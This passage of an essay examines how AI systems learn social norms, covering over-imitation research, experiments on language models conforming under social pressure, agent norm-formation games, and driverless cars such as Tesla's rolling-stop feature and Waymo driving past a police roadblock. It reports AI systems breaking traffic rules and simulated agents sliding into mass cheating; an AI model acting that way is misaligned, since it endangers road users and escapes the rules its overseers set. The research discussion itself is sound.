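Even a newcomer that adopted only the lightning bolt might not have learned a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The bolt works like a password, which a newcomer can learn without any belief about what the members think it *ought* to do. The rules also involve no conflict of interest, whereas refusing a bribe means giving up money. On the sanction-based view, however, predicting the refusals may be enough to count as learning a norm.

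### Children copy pointless actions too

Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation. In a typical experiment, an adult takes a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, adding a step that plainly does nothing. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, three- and four-year-olds copy the pointless step, as do adults, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out any step they recognise as irrelevant.

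Copying of this kind can be a sign of norm learning. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe how, when a puppet takes a turn after the child and skips the pointless step, children often criticise it without prompting. They seem to have concluded from one adult's conduct that everyone should include the step.

Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike the models, copy selectively. In *Rational over-imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016), preschoolers considered material costs when deciding whether to copy irrelevant actions. Children at first copy helpful and harmful adults equally, but prefer the helpful ones once they know the task can be solved in more than one way.

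People aren't always so selective. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high levels of over-imitation among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and suggests that fairly indiscriminate copying continues beyond early childhood. In another experiment, children who thought the goal was to build a tower kept copying the steps even when it meant ending up with fewer marshmallows.

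The children's task is also easier in one respect, because a child can see that a step does nothing to the box. A star and a lightning bolt both look pointless to a newcomer to the debate, who can learn only from the members' reactions that the star matters less. A closer comparison would test people in the same debate.

### Yielding to information or to social pressure

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people go along with a group. In informational conformity, people treat others' judgements as evidence about the right answer. In normative conformity, they want acceptance or hope to avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tested six models for both kinds in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026).

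Each model took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people who were voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other. They then changed a sentence about the situation and recorded whether the model switched its vote more often.

| What the prompt said | Models that switched more often |
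|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The others are regular colleagues, not strangers | 4 of 6 |
| The others have seen the room and noted its colours and lighting | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes add social pressure, and the last adds information. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to any of them. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a named ballot but switched much more often when the vote affected its performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already switched every time on a named ballot, so the third change couldn't increase its switching rate.

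Bito and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B changed when the ballot became named and when the others became better informed. The two changes pointed in different directions in the early layers but became much more alike in the last few. This may mean that different processes lead to the same vote. But the sentences that told the model about the ballot and about the others differ in content, so some difference would probably appear even if conformity worked the same way in both cases.

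Normative conformity is different from a normative expectation. The colleagues said which fruit they preferred, but they didn't say that the model ought to vote for it. A named ballot or a performance review mainly suggests that a dissenter might be penalized, so the experiment is closer to a test of how models respond to expected sanctions.

It also shows how a model could misjudge whose opinion counts. Four of the six models were more likely to follow a speaker whose earlier proposals had won support. Three were also more likely to follow a different speaker in a shirt of the same colour, and one was less likely to.

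### Can agents create norms of their own?

The colleagues in that meeting were lines of text, so none of them could react to the vote. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that conformity in a similar one-sided experiment isn't a norm among the models. The models reproduce a pattern that people once maintained among themselves and wrote about. To find out whether a group of agents has a norm of its own, Anagnou and Salge propose three tests:

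1. Does the agents' behaviour become more alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear if the agents can no longer reward or punish one another? If it persists, did they maintain it that way earlier?
3. Does the group settle on different behaviour when the experiment starts again under similar conditions?

Anagnou and Salge apply these tests to a naming game in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of ten names. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The groups settled on a shared name, and the name varied between runs, so Anagnou and Salge count it as a norm. In Bicchieri's terms it is a convention, because the agents are rewarded only for matching. In a follow-up study, groups above a certain size always settled on the same word because the models' slight preferences added up, so the result failed the third test.

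Anagnou and Salge also describe a donor game that comes closer to a social norm, because giving leaves the donor with less. Twelve copies of one model decided how much to give one another. After each game, the half with the higher scores survived, and new agents learned from their advice. Over ten generations, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more and copies of GPT-4o gave less. In other work, agents developed metanorms, punishing those who failed to punish cheats. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they did so only through conversation. But when the prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended in almost universal cheating, and agents punished those who had punished the cheats.

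Anagnou and Salge point out that the experimenters gave the agents their goals in these games, for example by telling them to end with as many units as possible. The results show that models can sustain a norm when they have something to gain from it. The results are weaker evidence of which norms would arise among office agents with instructions as vague as "get a good deal".

There seems to be no published study that measures both empirical and normative expectations among interacting agents. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a promising setting for one, in which agents that share a resource propose norms in their own words and vote on them. A researcher could ask each agent to predict what the others will do and what they approve of, then check the predictions against the others' harvests and votes.

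The discussion experiment in YS measured part of this. The simulated people estimated private opposition, but were not asked to predict what the others would say or do. Two of the results for Kimi-K2.7 also need checking, because they can't both be right. YS reports that its agents' average estimate was 42 per cent, but also that only 0.1 per cent of them gave an estimate below half.

A small change to the debate experiment would show whether a newcomer that copies the star has mistaken it for a rule or is only being cautious. Before each message, a researcher could ask the newcomer how many of the members' next ten messages will contain a star, and whether the members would answer a message without one. The right answers are about five and yes if the star is one member's habit, but ten and no if it is the rule.

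## What should an AI do when conduct and approval disagree?

An AI may correctly learn that people often break a rule they approve of. It then has to either follow the rule or copy what people do. Designers of driverless cars already face this choice at stop signs, where the law requires a full stop but many drivers slow to walking pace and roll through.

Suppose that at a quiet four-way stop, 38 of every 100 drivers stop completely and 62 roll through, while 80 think drivers ought to stop. These figures are invented, but one carmaker has programmed its cars to roll through such stops.

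### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent new software to owners who were trying out Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that drives the car while a person supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the software let a car go through an all-way stop without stopping, but only if:

- the owner had switched the feature on;
- the car was approaching the intersection at less than 5.6 miles per hour;
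- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- it could see well enough;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

In January 2022 Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and then decided to disable the feature in all 53,822 cars that had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the feature a safety defect, even though the software had done what its designers intended.

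The issue came back when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because they might not stop completely (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million more after 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights (Carrier Management, 2025). That month Tesla revived a driving mode called "Mad Max", and people soon reported that cars using it rolled through stop signs. NHTSA replied that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*).

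Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has been making its driverless cars "confidently assertive", as one of its directors told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes Waymos that start rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly cleared it, as most human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to stop fully at stop signs, as the law requires, although a San Francisco resident had heard from a friend about one that didn't.

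### What each option recommends

Stopped delivery trucks pose a different problem. If one blocks a driver's lane on a road with a double yellow line, she has to either cross the line or obstruct traffic, and both are against the rules. Most people drive around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. The table compares what five policies recommend in the two situations.

| Policy | Quiet four-way stop | Truck blocking the lane |
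|---|---|---|
| Do what most drivers do | Roll through | Cross the line when it is clear |
| Do what most people say is required | Stop | Unclear, because two requirements conflict |
| Comply if enough others do | Roll through, if "enough" means at least half | Cross the line when it is clear |
| Ask someone | Depends on who answers | Wait for an answer, and block the road meanwhile |
| Learn from people within fixed limits | Stop if the limit is traffic law, perhaps roll if the limit is danger to others | Wait if the limit is traffic law, cross when clear if it is danger to others |

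### Doing what most drivers do

The best reason for a self-driving car to copy other drivers is that they can then predict what it will do. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign might hit it if it stops.

This doesn't seem to have been the reason for Tesla's feature. It worked only when the car detected no relevant moving cars nearby, so there was nobody to surprise, unless Tesla ignored cars approaching from behind. The feature probably did little more than save its users a few seconds per intersection.

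In other situations, common practice prevents accidents. California's highway police sometimes hold back traffic by zigzagging slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that he had never heard of this manoeuvre when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. A Waymo in the same situation tried to drive past them. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November 2026, after this incident and another in which three Waymos entered a construction zone. Later that month Waymo recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where someone directs traffic by hand.

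At the police roadblock, copying what human drivers normally do would have been safer than treating the road as open. We can distinguish such cases from the stop sign by asking what happens if the car doesn't follow the custom. A car that stops fully on an empty street loses a few seconds, but one that drives past the police could reach people standing on a road they believe is closed.

### Doing what people say is required

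Drivers who roll through stop signs may still want everyone to stop, and a car that stops does what they would ask of it. Some language models already tend to follow approval rather than conduct. In the whistleblower study, models predicted that people would stay silent but chose to speak up themselves. Following approval also keeps a car from picking up bad habits just because they are common.

But the AI needs a way to deal with conflicting requirements. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that adds up a penalty for each violation, with larger penalties for stronger norms and longer violations. Suppose, with invented weights, that the penalty is 10 points a second for crossing a double line and 2 for obstructing traffic. Going around the truck takes 5 seconds and adds 50 points, while waiting 5 minutes for it to leave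 adds 600, so the car should go around.

Now suppose the car loses 5 points for each second it spends rolling through a stop sign, or 15 points over 3 seconds. If it stops for 3 seconds instead, it loses nothing on an empty street and 6 points if someone is waiting behind, so it should stop either way. The same method recommends breaking a traffic rule in the earlier example and following one here, and using it doesn't require knowing how many drivers break either rule. But the answer depends on the weights, and a simple sum leaves out dangers such as an oncoming car.

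People may also say they support a stricter rule than they want. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that she doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely in a quiet neighbourhood with no one around. If many people who endorse the rule feel the same, a survey asking only whether drivers "ought to stop" would overstate how strictly they want it applied.

### Complying if others do

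An AI could also comply conditionally, as Bicchieri's norm followers do. This is a reasonable way to share burdens, because it protects people who cooperate from those who take advantage of them. The InsideEVs article *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* gives an example of the problem. A car that always gives way rewards drivers who push in front of it and delays its own passengers.

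The argument doesn't apply to the empty intersection, where nobody benefits from the passenger's delay if the car stops. She loses the same few seconds whether other drivers stop or not.

Conditional compliance also works differently in a fleet. People have different thresholds, so a small drop in compliance usually changes the behaviour of only a few of them, but cars running the same software could all share one threshold. If Waymo's cars stopped only where at least 40 per cent of drivers did, and the measured share fell from 41 to 39 per cent, every car in the fleet would start rolling through at once. A designer could vary the thresholds, but would then have to justify to a pedestrian who was nearly hit why that car had a higher threshold than others.

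### Asking someone

An AI that doesn't know what to do can ask. This works for an office assistant about to send an email, since waiting a minute for an answer rarely does harm. A self-driving car approaching an intersection has no time to ask, so its designers have to ask in advance.

They also have to decide whom to ask. Tesla in effect asked the owner, who had to switch the rolling stop on. But the owner arrives sooner, while pedestrians and other drivers share the risk. The regulator represents them better, but the two meetings between Tesla and the regulator listed in the recall report took place about 15 months after the feature was first on the road.

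Deferring to a regulator has drawbacks too. Regulators may be slow to answer, and their answers may not cover unusual situations. They are also accountable for crashes, but not for the time that millions of passengers lose at empty intersections, so they may prefer stricter rules than most people want. This hardly matters for a stop sign, but it would matter more if a regulator forbade cars from ever crossing a double line.

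### Learning within fixed limits

The last option lets an AI learn most norms from people but gives it some that people's conduct can't override. Malle and colleagues recommend this partly because nobody would want a robot to learn what is acceptable by trial and error among real people. They know that some people will try to corrupt the robot, and trust the rest of the community to counteract them. That might work against a few pranksters, but not at our intersection, where most drivers would teach the car the same bad habit.

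Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, wants stronger protection against bad data. His main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was repeating their abuse within hours. He argues that such a system can have good moral beliefs only if it happens to learn from good data. He proposes that an AI separate two questions: "what does this population think should be done?" and "what do I think should be done?" An abusive message is evidence about the first, but the AI should answer the second from basic principles, such as not harming people.

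Olson also proposes a test, adapted from research on how children tell moral rules from conventions:

1. Train the system on ordinary judgements, such as that one should wear a suit to a meeting and should not hit people with a bat.
2. Train it again on data that reverses those judgements, or adds exceptions, such as that harming people is fine in a coffee shop.
3. Ask it the same questions before and after the second round.

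Its answer about suits should change, because a convention depends on what people accept, but its answer about bats should stay the same. A self-driving car that passed such a test might learn that drivers in some town slow down at stop signs without stopping, but it would not learn to endanger a cyclist, however much local driving it observed.

One objection is that fixed principles just put the designers' opinions above everyone else's. Olson replies that the principles should be abstract enough not to depend on one society's outlook. But abstract principles need interpretation. Tesla's feature, for example, followed a common practice within fixed limits, since it worked only at low speed and with nobody detected nearby. Tesla considered those limits safe, but acknowledged in its recall report that entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

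Fixed limits still seem the best starting point, provided they are based on danger to others and not only on the law. A car that could never break a traffic rule would wait behind the truck indefinitely, and might stay at a red light while a police officer waved it through. Within the limits, the designers could let the car follow custom where that prevents accidents or keeps traffic moving. Where custom only saves time, they could have the car do what people say is required, so it would stop at the quiet intersection.

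### Is the car one of the drivers?

All five options treat the car as a new member of a community of drivers. But it isn't clear that a driverless car belongs to the population whose norm it is learning, or that it has anything like the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition.

Punishment doesn't affect a driverless car the way it affects a person. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). It may therefore make more sense to treat the company, rather than the car, as the norm follower. Its engineers and managers have expectations about rival companies, customers and regulators,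 and they can change the software if those expectations change.

The theory also assumes that there is regular conduct to form expectations about, and driverless cars don't yet have much of it. Bindley describes Waymos as the most polite drivers in San Francisco until they became more assertive, and Tesla and Waymo have made different choices about stop signs. A Waymo that tried to learn how driverless cars behave by observing other Waymos would mostly be observing cars that run its own software, and it might then treat its own habits as an established norm.

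### What people expect of an AI acting for them

Even if driverless cars behaved consistently, people might not judge them by the standard they apply to each other. Drossler, who didn't want to wait behind a stopping Waymo, rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it's safe, but she doesn't entirely trust the cars to assess the risk.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people hold language models to a different standard when the models make decisions on someone's behalf. They used Krupka and Weber's method. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game. For about half of the participants, the dictator chose the division, and for the rest, she delegated the choice to a language model.

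An equal split got the highest rating in both groups. But participants rated 8 of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when the model made them, including every division that left the dictator with more than half. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating for giving away £4 was 0.21 lower when the model did it.

This seems to reflect a stricter standard of fairness for machines, but the rating for an equal split, which isn't stingy, also fell, by 0.20. Participants may therefore partly have disapproved of leaving such a decision to a machine at all. That disapproval can't explain everything, because the ratings for giving away £8 or more showed no clear difference.

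In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. They considered a rejection about as appropriate from a language model as from a person, so they didn't seem to mind a model enforcing fairness. They found it more acceptable than usual to reject an offer that gave the responder more than half when a model made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model shouldn't be too generous with the money of the person it acts for.

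These results concern small sums in two Western countries, and they measure only normative expectations, not how participants thought a model would actually divide the money. Still, they give reason to doubt that people will excuse an AI for a violation they often commit themselves. People may agree that everyone should stop at the stop sign and still be less forgiving of a robotaxi that doesn't than of a human driver who doesn't.

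The answer may also depend on whether people imagine owning the machine or meeting it. Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier research in which people agreed that a driverless car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but wouldn't want such a car themselves. A manufacturer that surveyed only its customers could therefore misjudge what the public would accept.

### How a fleet changes the norm it follows

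A car that copies other drivers also becomes an example to them. One car makes little difference, but a large fleet can change how common a behaviour appears to be.

The earlier calculation based on the red-light task gives a rough idea of the effect. If *c* per cent of all cars stop, the share of human drivers who stop next time is 25 + 0.34*c*, and compliance settles at the 38 per cent we assumed for our intersection. Now suppose that a fifth of the cars are driverless, and let *h* be the percentage of human drivers who stop and *s* the percentage of driverless cars that do. Then

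*c* = 0.8*h* + 0.2*s*

and compliance settles at these levels:

| What the driverless cars do | Human drivers who stop | All cars that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop as often as people do | 38% | 38% |
| Always roll through, as most people do | 34% | 27% |
| Always stop | 44% | 55% |

Human drivers roll through stop signs 62 per cent of the time. A fleet that copied them in proportion would do the same, but a fleet that always does what most drivers do rolls through every time. This makes the violation look more common than it was, and some people who used to stop no longer do. If the fleet then measures conduct again, it finds an even higher rate of rolling through.

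The calculation applies answers about a laboratory task to real traffic, and it assumes that people treat driverless cars like other drivers. They might instead dismiss a Waymo that stops as a machine obeying its program. People in the red-light task also responded more to bad examples than to good ones, so the benefit of a fleet that always stops is less certain than the harm of one that never stops.

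Driverless cars may be especially noticeable examples, since people can recognise them and generalise from one to the rest. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and 4,178 in 2025. Its service also grew sharply, so the increase doesn't show that the cars committed more violations per mile. Residents don't see that rate, though, only more illegally parked Waymos.

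Strict compliance can distort expectations too. Suppose most drivers privately think a full stop on an empty street is pointless, but each believes the others support it. A fleet that always stops makes the rule look more widely accepted, although its cars may stop only because the manufacturer wants to avoid police notices. Drivers who take the fleet's behavior as a sign of public support have even less reason to say what they think.

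A fleet could keep stopping at the stop sign without hiding this disagreement if its manufacturer said publicly that the cars stop because the law requires it, and that their stopping is not evidence of what residents want. A city deciding whether to replace the stop sign with a yield sign could also count human drivers separately from the fleet, and ask residents in an anonymous survey what they think of the rule and what they believe their neighbours think.
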